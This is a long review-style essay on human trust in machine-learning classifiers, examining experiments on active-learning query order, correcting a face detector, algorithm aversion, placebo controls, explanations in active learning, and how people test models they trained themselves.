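This explanation doesn't account for participants' belief that the classifier had been updated between training and testing, which should have made earlier errors a weaker guide to its current accuracy. The low-confidence group still trusted it less during the test, after an apparent improvement. They may have doubted that 25 labels could change much, or they may have remembered the errors. Iuzzolino and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang, Wickens and Hölttä-Otto in which trust fell more after a bad recommendation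 than it rose after a good one, so trust would be slow to recover from an early run of errors.

### When order does matter

The order in which people see correct and wrong answers can affect trust if the contrast is strong enough and people notice the errors. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods with labels from a simulated classifier. Everyone saw the same 19 correct and 21 wrong labels, but half saw all the correct ones first and half saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the rest knew little about the subject.

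The experienced participants rated their trust higher on average when the correct labels came first. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because they gave eight ratings during the session, one after every five pictures. Halfway through, the correct-first group had seen 19 correct labels out of 20 and the wrong-first group had seen none, so even a perfectly fair observer would have given different ratings at that point.

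The final accuracy estimates are more convincing. By then everyone had seen the same 40 labels, yet experienced participants gave a higher estimate if the correct ones had come first. Some explained why a late improvement had not persuaded them. One noticed that the system got much better but found its earlier misidentifications "too scandalous". Only 8 of the 27 experienced participants in the wrong-first group described a rise in trust, and 5 described a fall, although the labels had gone from all wrong to all correct.

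Even here, the effect on final trust is uncertain, because the difference between the two orders in a longer trust questionnaire after the session was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Novices showed no effect of order on any of these measures. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both groups, probably because they could not recognise many of its errors.

The sorted policies for dog images tested anchoring less severely than this experiment did, because low-confidence labels were still right more often than not and everyone saw another 25 images in random order before filling in the questionnaire. The two studies are compatible if first impressions matter mainly when the person can see that early performance is terrible. Nourani and colleagues did not ask anyone to train the classifier, so it remains unclear whether correcting the early errors would strengthen or soften a bad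 first impression.

### Whether to change the query policy

Iuzzolino and colleagues propose that active learning systems use random, low-to-high or high-to-low queries where long-term trust is important. Asking only about high-confidence examples would produce the most trust, but the classifier would learn very little. They suggest that the mixed policies might preserve both trust and efficient learning.

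There is reason to doubt the second half of this proposal, which their experiment could not test because the classifier did not learn. The two sorted policies reorder a random selection of images, so a classifier trained on the whole batch would end up the same as with random sampling and lose the advantage of active learning. In the book-review task, the typical classifier that Levonian and colleagues trained on 200 labels reached an F1 of 0.91 with uncertainty sampling and 0.83 with random sampling. A designer who switched policies to gain half a point of trust might end up with a classifier that people trust more but that performs worse.

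Levonian and colleagues tested a different mixture. They chose two of every ten reviews at random and the other eight by uncertainty sampling, and estimated performance from the random ones alone. This reduced the bias but made the estimate noisier. After 200 labels, the estimate would be based on 40 reviews and, for a classifier with 80% accuracy, have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. An interface could mark the random examples as typical and let people judge the classifier by them. The study did not test this with people because its user was simulated, and the effect on trust is unknown.

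Telling people a system's accuracy may help less than designers hope. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites an experiment by Yin and co-workers in which people trusted a system more when they were initially told its accuracy was high, but the effect weakened once they experienced a lower accuracy. Uncertainty sampling also causes people to experience a lower accuracy than the one stated.

A system can also choose questions partly to show the person what it has learned. In two user studies, *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) compared a robot arm that did this with one that asked only the most informative questions. One of the studies measured whether people thought the robot was ready for use, which is closer to the decision a trainer has to make than a general rating of trust.

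More recent work has mostly varied things other than the policy that selects the examples. Honeycutt and colleagues' 2026 experiments, for instance, varied the kind of feedback people gave. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of query policies with a classifier that actually learns. In such a study, uncertainty sampling should produce the more accurate classifier, while random sampling should make the classifier look better during training. If people then trusted the less accurate classifier more, the mismatch between trust and accuracy would be stronger than any that a simulated learner of constant accuracy can show.

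## Whether giving feedback raises or lowers trust

In the dog-breed experiment, everyone gave the same kind of feedback and the researchers varied the images. Other experiments have kept the outputs the same and varied the feedback. People who can correct a system have some control over it, which might make them more willing to tolerate its faults. But each correction makes them stop at a mistake and spend time on it, so giving feedback could raise or lower their trust.

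### Correcting a face detector

In 2020, Honeycutt and colleagues predicted that people would trust a face detector more if it improved after their corrections, and less if it did not. They based this on earlier research in which members of human teams placed more trust in leaders who considered their input.

Their 153 participants reviewed the output of a simulated face detector on 90 photographs, 60 of which contained people. The detector drew a box around each face it found, but on 18 photographs it boxed something that was not a face or missed a face. All participants judged whether each output was right. About half also had to correct the errors by deleting false boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the detector would learn from the corrections between rounds, and told the others that their judgements would go to the research team after the session. In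 each group, some participants saw the detector's accuracy rise over three rounds, some saw it stay at 80% and some saw it fall.

Participants who repaired errors gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy (F(1,147) = 6.99) and reported less trust in it (F(1,147) = 7.61). If repairing errors made no difference, chance would produce either result less than 1% of the time. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups of about equal size, with *N* people in total, it converts roughly into a difference in standard deviations:

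d ≈ 2√(F/N).

This gives 0.43 standard deviations for estimated accuracy and 0.45 for trust. The difference in trust between the extreme query policies in the dog-breed experiment was larger, at about 0.7.

Participants noticed how accuracy changed. Those who saw it rise rated the change 1.4 standard deviations more favourably than those who saw it stay constant, who rated it 0.5 standard deviations more favourably than those who saw it fall. But the change had no detectable effect on their final trust ratings. Contrary to the prediction, correcting errors seemed to lower trust whether the detector got better or worse.

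The experiment was too small to test that prediction well, because it split 153 people into six groups. If repairing errors lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations when accuracy stayed constant or fell, but had no effect when accuracy rose, an experiment of this size would detect that pattern only about a quarter of the time.

The questions may also have contributed to the lower trust. The trust score averaged ratings of three statements from Madsen and Gregor's scale, one of which compares the system's outputs with those of "a highly competent person". Someone who has just drawn the correct boxes has seen what a competent person can do, and may judge the detector by a higher standard.

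### Repairing errors or believing that the system learns

Unlike the other group, participants who repaired errors had also heard that the detector was learning, and they had to wait between rounds while it supposedly updated. So they might have trusted it less because of the repairs, because it did not seem to learn, or because the waiting annoyed them.

The first of three experiments that Honeycutt and colleagues published in July 2026 separated the effect of the repairs from the effect of believing that the detector learns. It used the same detector, whose accuracy stayed at 80%, and compared four groups totaling 107 people. The researchers reused data from 2020 for two of the groups.

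| | Told that the detector learns | Told that answers go to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired errors | 2020 data | New data |
| Only judged outputs right or wrong | New data | 2020 data |

If the groups in 2020 were about equal in size, roughly half of the 107 people had already contributed to the earlier result, so this is not an independent replication. Each row and each column of the table contains one reused group and one new one. If the newer participants were generally more trusting, that difference would cancel out in a comparison of the rows or the columns, but it would bias a test of whether repairs matter more to people who think the detector learns, because that test compares the two reused groups with the two new ones.

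People who were told that the detector learned did not differ detectably in their estimates of its accuracy (F(1,103) = 0.17) or in their trust. Repairing errors had no significant effect on trust either. Its effect on estimated accuracy was borderline (F(1,103) = 3.71). The researchers report p = 0.050 and treat the effect as not significant, although that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.057. People who repaired errors thought that the detector had changed more for the worse, but this difference only just reached significance.

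These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy when there was an objectively correct answer, and in the introduction that people who gave the more interactive kind of feedback trusted the system less. Both statements fit the 2020 experiment, but the 2026 analysis found no significant effect on trust.

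The newer experiment doesn't refute the older one, though. By the same conversion as before, the effect on estimated accuracy was 0.37 standard deviations, close to the 0.43 found in 2020, and it missed significance mainly because the sample was smaller. The researchers give no F value for trust, so the two effects on trust cannot be compared. An experiment with 107 people would fail to detect a true effect of 0.45 about a third of the time. Repairing errors probably lowers estimates of accuracy. It may also lower trust, but the only evidence for that comes from the 2020 experiment.

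The clearest result of the 2026 experiment was a drop in participants' estimates of the detector's accuracy between the first round and the last, averaged over all four groups (F(2,206) = 11.88). The detector was actually right on 80% of the images in every round. The researchers found no sign that the decline depended on whether people repaired errors or had heard that the detector was learning.

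### The same design with textbook passages

In many studies where feedback had a good effect, people were adjusting a system to their own preferences. Honeycutt and colleagues therefore reused their study design with a task that left more room for opinion. A classifier sorted short textbook passages into history and computer science, and displayed the five words that contributed most to each decision. Every passage clearly belonged to one subject, but people could reasonably disagree about which five words were most relevant.

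The classifier was a real naive Bayes model, a simple type that adds up the evidence from each word in a passage. To give it faults that people could spot, the researchers trained it on only the first 70% of each book and reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as signs of history. In each of three rounds of 15 passages, it labelled 80% correctly, and it never learned from anyone's feedback.

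All participants judged the labels and rated the relevance of the five words. They did so in one of three roles:

- **Reviewers** did nothing else, and heard that their answers were for quality control.
- **Label correctors** heard that the classifier would learn from their corrected labels and their ratings of the words.
- **Word correctors** also chose and ranked a better set of words.

The first text experiment had 144 crowdworkers, who all saw the passages in the same order. The second had 94 computer science students and rotated the order of the rounds. Neither found a significant effect of role on estimated accuracy or trust (F = 0.85 for trust among the crowdworkers and 1.51 among the students). However, the degrees of freedom for the students' trust test imply 104 people, the number before the researchers excluded ten for failing a quality check.

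This time, estimates of accuracy rose over the rounds. Crowdworkers' estimates rose from each round to the next, and students' estimates were higher in the last round than in the first. The rise explained about 17% of the variation in the crowdworkers' estimates but less than 5% in the students'. Part of the crowdworkers' rise may therefore have come from the particular passages in the later rounds, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

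The face detector and the text classifier had the same constant accuracy, but people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. A developer who relied on users' impressions to judge how either system had changed would have been wrong.

### Whether errors become more memorable

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting the detector's errors made those errors easier to remember. Participants could confirm a correct output quickly, but had to delete or draw boxes to fix a wrong one. When they later estimated the detector's accuracy, the errors may have come to mind more readily than the many correct outputs. Psychologists call it availability bias when people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples.

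The explanation fits several findings. Repairing errors would make them memorable whether or not people believed that the detector was learning, and that belief made no detectable difference in 2026. Remembering more errors would also lower people's estimates of accuracy, whereas finding the repairs tedious would give them less reason to report a lower percentage. A difference in attention is unlikely to be the cause, because the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged many of the errors. The groups probably differed in what they remembered or how much weight they gave it.

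However, neither face experiment tested participants' memory. A further study could ask participants afterwards which images the detector had got wrong, or make them work just as hard on correct outputs, for instance by tracing each correct box. If memory is responsible for the difference between the groups, tracing should remove most of it by making the correct outputs more memorable.

Memory for errors also can't explain the trends over the rounds, though it may explain why people who repaired faces gave lower estimates than people who did not. Participants had seen 6 errors by the face detector after the first round and 18 by the end of the session. If the earlier errors affected their judgement of the last round, their estimates would fall, as they did. But people who read textbook passages also saw errors accumulate, from 3 to 9, and their estimates rose.

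### Objective and subjective feedback

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast between faces and texts to how subjective the feedback was. Whether a region of a photograph contains a face is a matter of fact, so correcting the detector means fixing an obvious failure. Choosing the most relevant words is partly subjective, so it may feel more like teaching the classifier one's own way of thinking. People might also come to accept the classifier's logic, which would make it seem to improve.

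They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment, and the tasks differed in other ways too. The text classifier displayed reasons for its decisions, while a box around a face explains very little. People who worked out that the word "hardware" misled the classifier could anticipate some of its errors and may have been less bothered by them. Any resulting difference in trust would have nothing to do with whether the feedback was subjective.

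The text experiments provide some evidence against the researchers' explanation. Reviewers gave no feedback meant for the classifier, and the researchers found no sign that their estimates of its accuracy rose any less. So giving subjective feedback cannot be necessary for the rise, though seeing the classifier's reasons might be. The label correctors fixed objective mistakes, since no passage was ambiguous, but they did not trust the classifier detectably less than the reviewers did. This second result is compatible with the memory explanation, because switching a label between two subjects takes much less work than redrawing boxes.

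The contrast in trust is also weaker than the researchers' discussion implies. In the 2026 paper, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, either for faces or for texts. The claim that subjective feedback avoids a loss of trust therefore compares the drop found in 2020 with two null results from fairly small experiments. With about 48 crowdworkers in each role, a comparison of two roles would miss an effect of 0.45 standard deviations about 40% of the time. Among the students, it would miss an effect of that size more than half the time.

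### Control over a forecast

Evidence that control makes people more willing to use a system comes mainly from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model's forecasts in place of their own. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more for accurate official forecasts.

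The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. That share was 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 online participants, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. The figure was 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for up to 5, and 68% for up to 2. Being able to change the forecasts at all seemed to matter much more than the size of the change allowed. People who could change a forecast by up to 2 percentiles changed it by only 1.3 on average.

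The model's known accuracy was the same in every condition, so being able to adjust its forecasts changed people's willingness to use it independently of its performance. In the first study, this option more than doubled the share of people who chose the model. Their stated opinions changed much less. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked about confidence in the model and estimates of its error in the first two studies, and found no differences between conditions that they considered interesting. Measuring confidence alone would therefore have shown little of the effect on people's choices.

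A third study, with 818 people, separated satisfaction from confidence more directly. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method and rated the method before learning how well they had done. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to use them unchanged, by slightly over half a standard deviation on a rough conversion from the published statistics. They were only slightly more confident that the method had performed well, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation, which was not statistically significant.

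At the end of the study, however, people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round had more confidence in it, relative to themselves, than people who had to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to let it forecast alone in the second round (30% against 12%). This may reflect a lower opinion of themselves rather than a higher opinion of the model. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not found out how hard the task was. Dietvorst and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the difference in choices.

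Relying on the model was a good idea in this task. In the second round, people who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. The comparison is imperfect because people chose their own method, but the first two studies also found that people did better when they could adjust the model. Letting people adjust a model might do harm if it is less accurate than they are.

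The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts. Letting participants adjust them by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 21% to 41%. For the algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46% to 69%. People may be more willing to commit to any imperfect advice if they can change it a little.

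### Controls that do nothing

Participants in these forecasting studies had real control, because an adjusted forecast counted towards their pay. A placebo control appears to change something but does not. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and co-workers gave people controls for a social media feed and found that they were more satisfied when controls were present, whether or not the controls worked. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), describe the same study as showing that such controls also increase trust.

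When the feed did not do what users expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. A person training a classifier might similarly blame her own labels for its mistakes and keep trusting it. That would be harder to do with a detector that mistakenly puts a box around a tree.

A larger study found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Each participant had either no control, a slider that filtered posts by popularity, a placebo slider that shuffled them, or a button that swapped the first two threads. The earlier study had found that a placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two conditions was about 0.13 points.

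One reason for the small effect is that fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it. Hsu and colleagues' fitted model suggests that using the fake slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12% and had a similarly small effect on satisfaction. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one. Comparisons based on slider use are less reliable than comparisons between assigned conditions, because participants chose whether to use the slider.

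The placebo slider in the earlier study may also have improved the feed. That study displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new posts even when the filter was fake. In the newer study, people could get more posts by scrolling. The earlier placebo may therefore not have shown what the feeling of control does by itself.

Kosch and colleagues tested the effect of believing that a system adapts, without giving people any control over it. They told participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to their stress and effort, but it did neither. In the second of two experiments, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and afterwards they still believed that they had done better with it. They actually solved 61.2% with it and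 60.8% without it, or a little over 24 puzzles each time.

So people who held the false belief happened to have almost exactly the right expectations on average, while those who knew the truth were too pessimistic by about three puzzles. An accurate estimate therefore does not show that someone understands how a system works. People rated their own performance, not their trust in the AI, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of it.

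The result does not explain why telling people that a system adapts affected their ratings here but not in the face experiment. Performance on word puzzles varies for many reasons, so people can easily find signs that an AI is helping. A detector's failure to find a face in plain view is less open to interpretation. Also, participants who were told that the detector was learning agreed only slightly, on average, that it used their feedback correctly, and this belief may have been too weak to affect their other ratings much.

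There is also reason to doubt that a sense of control generally makes people overoptimistic. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) report 17 experiments, with 10,825 participants, that tested whether people think choosing for themselves, for example between equally good lottery tickets, improves their chance of a good outcome. Choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it actually made this more likely. This result agrees better with the small effect of the slider in 2025 than with the large one in 2018.

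### Feedback that gets ignored

Even if control makes a system more acceptable, people may resent giving feedback that changes nothing. Research on human teams suggests this, and Honeycutt and colleagues cite similar evidence that users of machines were more frustrated when they felt a system did not respond to their feedback than when they could not give any. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) lists "always honoring feedback" among the design principles for such systems, because people whose feedback is disregarded may stop giving it.

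Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), studied how explanations affect people's views of a model when they can or cannot give it feedback. According to a summary in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), explanations of a poor model increased frustration because they revealed its flaws, and being able to give feedback reduced that frustration. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations but could not respond.

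The findings of Smith-Renner and colleagues don't contradict the lower trust among people who repaired face detections, because frustration is different from distrust. A person can be annoyed by an accurate system that doesn't use her feedback, or enjoy correcting a system she doesn't trust.

People may have shown that lower trust because they felt ignored, since none of the repairs in the 2020 experiment had any effect. But the 2026 experiment included people who repaired errors knowing that the detector would not learn from their repairs. They had no reason to feel ignored, yet the researchers found no sign that they trusted the detector more than people who had heard that it was learning. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation, because the groups were small and the people who had heard that the detector was learning may not have firmly believed it.

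People are also poor judges of whether a system has used their feedback. In a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the system had used their feedback than people who saw it stay constant. But people who saw accuracy fall were not significantly less convinced than either of the other groups. The researchers suggest that this group had made the most repairs in the final round, just before answering, and that giving a lot of feedback made people feel that the system was using it.

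The opposite mistake is likely with a real learner. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, users may expect larger and faster changes than a learning algorithm can make. If Ruth corrects one label when her classifier already has 5,000 others, the correction may change none of the outputs she sees next, so she has no way to tell that the classifier has used it.

### What would reconcile the findings

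Some of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different measures and different kinds of control.

| Experiment | What people's input changed | Obvious errors | Measure | Effect of more control or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector, 2020 | Nothing | Yes | Rated trust | Lower |
| Face detector, 2026 | Nothing | Yes | Rated trust | None detected |
| Textbook passages, 2026 | Nothing | Yes, in the labels | Rated trust | None detected |
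| Student forecasts, 2016 | The forecast | No | Choice to use the model | Much higher |
| Twitter feed, 2025 | The posts displayed | No | Satisfaction | Slightly higher at most |

A person could prefer a system she can correct, as the forecasting studies found, and still think less of it after correcting it, as the face experiments found. In the forecasting studies, the option to adjust a model affected people's choices and satisfaction much more than their confidence.

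The benefit of making a correction also differed. People who adjusted a forecast immediately got a result they considered better, and their pay depended on that result. People who redrew a box gained only a supposedly better detector in the next round. They also had to fix every error, while adjusting a forecast was optional. Required work with no immediate benefit seems more likely to lower someone's opinion of a system than an optional adjustment that takes effect at once.

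How easily people can see errors may also matter. Anyone can see that a detector has missed a face, but people who adjusted a student's forecast did not yet know the right answer. They could believe they were improving the forecast even when they were making it worse.

One experiment could test the most important of these differences. All participants would see the same outputs at the same constant accuracy. Half would have to correct errors, while the others could choose whether to do so. In each half, the corrected output would count towards some people's pay but not others'. Everyone would estimate the system's accuracy, rate their trust in it and then choose whether to use it for another paid task. If the explanation above is right, trust should be lowest among people who had to make corrections that earned them nothing, and people who were free to make corrections that counted towards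 their pay should choose the system most often.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose compulsory correction lowers trust by 0.45 standard deviations when it is unrewarded and has no effect when it is rewarded. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 155 people in each of the four groups, or 620 in total, compared with 107 in the 2026 face experiment.

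## Trust in models that people have really trained

Experimenters know a simulated learner's accuracy because they set it. When people really train a model, experimenters have to measure its accuracy, and the easiest examples to test it on are the ones the trainer supplied. Both this test and the trainer can miss faults, and the trainer can notice some that the test misses.

### A cellist's ratings and cross-validation

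Fiebrink and colleagues worked with a professional cellist whose bow had sensors for tilt, acceleration, position and grip. She wanted classifiers that recognised her bowing, so that her playing could influence computer-generated sound and images. She used a program called the Wekinator to record examples and train a model, then tried the model by playing and rated it from 1 to 10. She could then change the examples and retrain. She built eight classifiers this way.

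After the study, the researchers took the six classifiers she had trained at least three times, calculated the cross-validation accuracy of each version, and correlated it with her ratings.

| What the classifier recognised | Correlation between rating and cross-validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Articulation (the style of stroke) | 0.93 |
| Speed | 0.65 |
| Vertical position of the bow | −0.44 |
| Bow on or off the string | −0.50 |
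| Horizontal position of the bow | −0.59 |
| Direction | −0.74 |

Accuracy was extremely important to the cellist, yet for four of the six classifiers she tended to prefer the versions that scored worse.

This can happen because cross-validation uses the trainer's own labels as the answer key, even though it tests each classifier only on examples it did not learn from. Suppose Ruth has labelled 100 letters, and the program repeatedly trains on 90 of them and tests on the other 10. If she has wrongly filed all the family solicitor's letters as private, a classifier that learns this mistake from the 90 will repeat it on the other 10, and the program will count those labels as correct. Cross-validation here therefore measures agreement with the trainer on the kind of examples she happened to provide.

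The cellist made a mistake like this in an early version of the horizontal-position classifier, when she mislabelled every example of one class. The examples were still easy to learn from, but the resulting model was useless. For the other three classifiers with negative correlations, the researchers think she had unknowingly varied something else along with the movement she wanted to teach. For instance, if she played all her down-strokes on one string and all her up-strokes on another, a classifier could score well by recognising the string. She found such problems by playing, corrected the examples, and eventually rated all four models 10.

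So for these four classifiers, her opinion was a better measure of how well the models worked than their scores were, despite the negative correlations. The exact coefficients are unreliable, because she retrained only 3.7 times per task on average. With three versions of a classifier, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as −0.74 almost half the time. The mislabelled examples are stronger evidence, because they explain how a bad model could get a good score.

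Her ratings also reflected things that accuracy doesn't measure. She minded less about errors that a human cellist might make. She complained when a label flickered as she moved gradually from one gesture to another, because she wanted a clean switch, wherever it came. She was also dissatisfied when a model gave the right label but assigned a fairly high probability to wrong ones, and once told it, "Come on, be more sure than that!"

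### When the goal is the user's own

Some models have no correct outputs to test against. Fiebrink and colleagues also spent ten weeks with seven composers, who used the Wekinator to build new instruments. A composer would pair a few gestures with a few sounds, train a neural network on the pairs, and then explore the sounds produced by gestures in between. Composers wanted these sounds to be complex and surprising, and none of them ran a cross-validation. The composer decides what counts as a good instrument, so there is no separate measure of accuracy to compare with the composer's satisfaction. The one exception is that some composers expected a gesture from the training set to reproduce its paired sound, which an outsider could check.

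Most models fall between the composers' instruments and Ruth's archive, where a letter is business or private regardless of what she wants. *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) describes a developer who trained a model to recognise noises in his home, such as the "ding" of the microwave. It worked well only in his home, which was good enough for him. A test with recordings from other people's kitchens would have correct answers to score against, but it would underrate the model for his purpose.

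People also change their goals as they train models. In a third study by Fiebrink and colleagues, 21 students built music systems controlled by gestures. Twelve changed their choice of gestures, either because a model failed to learn the original ones or because it did something unexpectedly useful with a new one. This complicates the comparison between opinion and performance, because a student who stops using the gestures that a model gets wrong will be happier with it even though its accuracy on those gestures has not changed. On average, students gave 4.9 out of 5 when asked whether their classifiers were reliable, and some of that reliability came from their choice of gestures.

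The user's judgement is thus the better standard when the user both sets the goal and will use the model. Even then, users need to try the model in conditions like those they will later use it in.

### Trust in a weak model and a stronger one

An active learner normally shows its trainer only a stream of examples to label. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) proposed also showing the model's prediction for each example, with an explanation, to encourage or discourage trust in the model as appropriate. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, tested a similar idea with people who trained a real model.

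Participants read short profiles from census data and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from features such as age, education and occupation. It retrained after every label, and uncertainty sampling then selected the profile with the least certain prediction. One group only labelled the profiles. A second group saw the model's prediction and said whether it was right. A third group also saw a bar chart of the features that had most influenced the prediction.

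Each participant taught two models, in random order, by answering 20 questions for each. The early model started with two labelled examples. The late model had already learned from 200 correct labels supplied by the researchers and had almost stopped improving. After each session, participants used eight items to rate how much they would trust the model in actual use. The researchers measured accuracy on a held-out quarter of the data. The table gives the preprint's results, with trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

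| What participants saw | Accuracy, early and late | Agreement, early and late | Trust, early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles only | 67%, 80% | 55%, 48% | 3.14, 3.00 |
| Predictions | 64%, 81% | 58%, 56% | 2.80, 2.71 |
| Predictions and explanations | 64%, 80% | 63%, 60% | 2.42, 2.99 |

Without explanations, people trusted the two models about equally, although the late one was far more accurate. Those who saw only profiles never saw a prediction, so they had almost no basis for judging the models, and an average close to 3, the middle of the scale, may mean that they didn't know. People in the second group did see predictions, but only on the uncertain cases that the query policy picked, where agreement can stay flat or fall as accuracy rises.

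Explanations also let people see that a model reasoned badly even when they were unsure about its answer. One participant asked, "how is divorce a positive thing". People trusted the early model less when they could see its reasons, which makes them less likely to stop training too early. Trust in the late model was about the same with explanations as with profiles alone (2.99 and 3.00).

The late model also probably didn't deserve much more trust than it got. Most people in the census data earned less than $80,000, so a model that always answered "less" would also have been right most of the time.

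These results come from 36 people, 12 in each group. In the preprint, the test of whether the change in trust differed between groups gave p = 0.050, right at the usual threshold. The published version reanalyses the same data, so it is not an independent confirmation. In its regression, which also accounts for differences between individuals, trust rose by 0.70 points more with explanations than with profiles alone (p = 0.03). The standard error is 0.31, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The researchers also tested several other outcomes.

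The two versions of the paper differ in other ways:

- **Agreement.** The preprint reports that people who saw explanations agreed with the model more often than people who saw only profiles (p < 0.01). The published version suggests that explanations mainly swayed people who had done badly in practice trials, and that they made these people accept more wrong predictions. People who had done well gave better labels with explanations than with predictions alone.
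- **Satisfaction.** In both versions, average satisfaction is almost a point lower with explanations than with profiles alone. The published version finds this drop only among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking.
- **Mental effort.** For the early model, the preprint gives an average of 4.08 for people who saw only profiles and 2.91 for those who saw explanations. The published averages are 2.08 and 3.00, which reverses the conclusion. One version may have scored the scale backwards.
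- **Trust with predictions alone.** The published table gives 3.83 for the early model instead of 2.80. This is probably a misprint, because a fall from 3.83 to 2.71 would be the largest change in trust in the experiment, and the text does not mention it.

People without AI experience trusted the models very highly when they saw only profiles, and explanations also seemed to lower that trust. If these people are the 11 participants who reported no knowledge of AI, each group had only about four of them. The experiment gives some reason to think that explanations help trust follow accuracy, but a larger experiment could easily fail to find the effect.

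### Testing a model on one's own photographs

Many people who train a model for themselves judge it by trying it a few times. In *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (Hong, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022), 12 blind people trained a phone app to tell apart three bags of snacks that felt much the same. They took 30 photographs of each bag. After each one, the app announced any problem it detected, such as blur or a bag partly out of the frame.

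When participants tested their finished models on new photographs of their own, the models were right 65% of the time on average. Average accuracy was 51% on the pooled test photographs of all 12 participants and 52% on photographs by nine blind people from an earlier study. Guessing among the three snacks would be right about a third of the time.

The lower figures do not prove that participants overestimated their models, because each app only had to work for the person who trained it. But 65% may also be too high an estimate of how well the models would work later, in other rooms and lighting, because participants took their test photographs soon after the training ones, typically at the same table.

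The tests were also very short. The paper gives an average of 3.7 test photographs, which is probably per snack rather than per person. Five participants whose numbers it lists took 60 between them, while 12 people averaging 3.7 each would have taken only about 44. Even with 11 photographs per person, a model with a true accuracy of 65% could easily score 50% or 80%.

Participants' satisfaction mostly followed the accuracy they had seen. Five were satisfied with their model's performance, six were dissatisfied and one was neutral. People whose models scored below 60% were generally dissatisfied. However, one person was satisfied at 60% and another at 40%, while the person with the most accurate model, who had seen no errors, was neutral.

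People with full sight also don't test their models rigorously enough. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) asked 100 crowdworkers to train a recogniser at home for three similar objects, such as three jars of spice, that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone". After the workers tested it on 15 photographs, the researchers asked what they would do differently if they trained it again.

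Twenty-two workers would have changed nothing, either because they were satisfied or because they had no idea what to change. Their models had an average F1 of 0.98 on their own test photographs, compared with about 0.68 for everyone else. However, 30 of the 100 workers did not vary the distance, angle, background or light in their test photographs, so they could not have learned whether their models would work in other conditions. The researchers had no common test because everyone had chosen different objects, so it is unknown how many of the 22 models would have passed one.

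In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021), 14 children aged 7 to 13 trained classifiers to recognise origami shapes and then swapped them with a partner. A partner can test a classifier harder than the child who trained it, because the partner does not know which pictures it handles well and is therefore less likely to avoid the difficult ones. Swapping led the children to compare what they had done and to experiment further. They also used the on-screen confidence scores to judge whether a model was confused, although a classifier can give a high score to a wrong answer.

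A swap suits a model meant to work for everybody. For a personal recogniser, a partner's photographs may be harder than any its owner will take. A better test would be photographs the owner took on another day and in another room.

### Credit, blame and effort

The blind participant who was satisfied at 40% blamed herself for the errors. She said that one of the bags, Fritos, "didn't work out, but that was probably my fault". Someone who blames how they trained the app has no reason to think less of the app itself, and may expect it to do well next time.

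She may have been partly right to blame her own photographs. Part of the bag was missing from 56% of participants' photographs at the start of training and from 37% at the end, so many of the models learned from poor examples. But the researchers had chosen shiny, crumpled bags of similar size and colour to make the task hard for a machine. They could test her explanation by training a model on an experienced photographer's pictures of the same bags. If that model did much better, she would be right.

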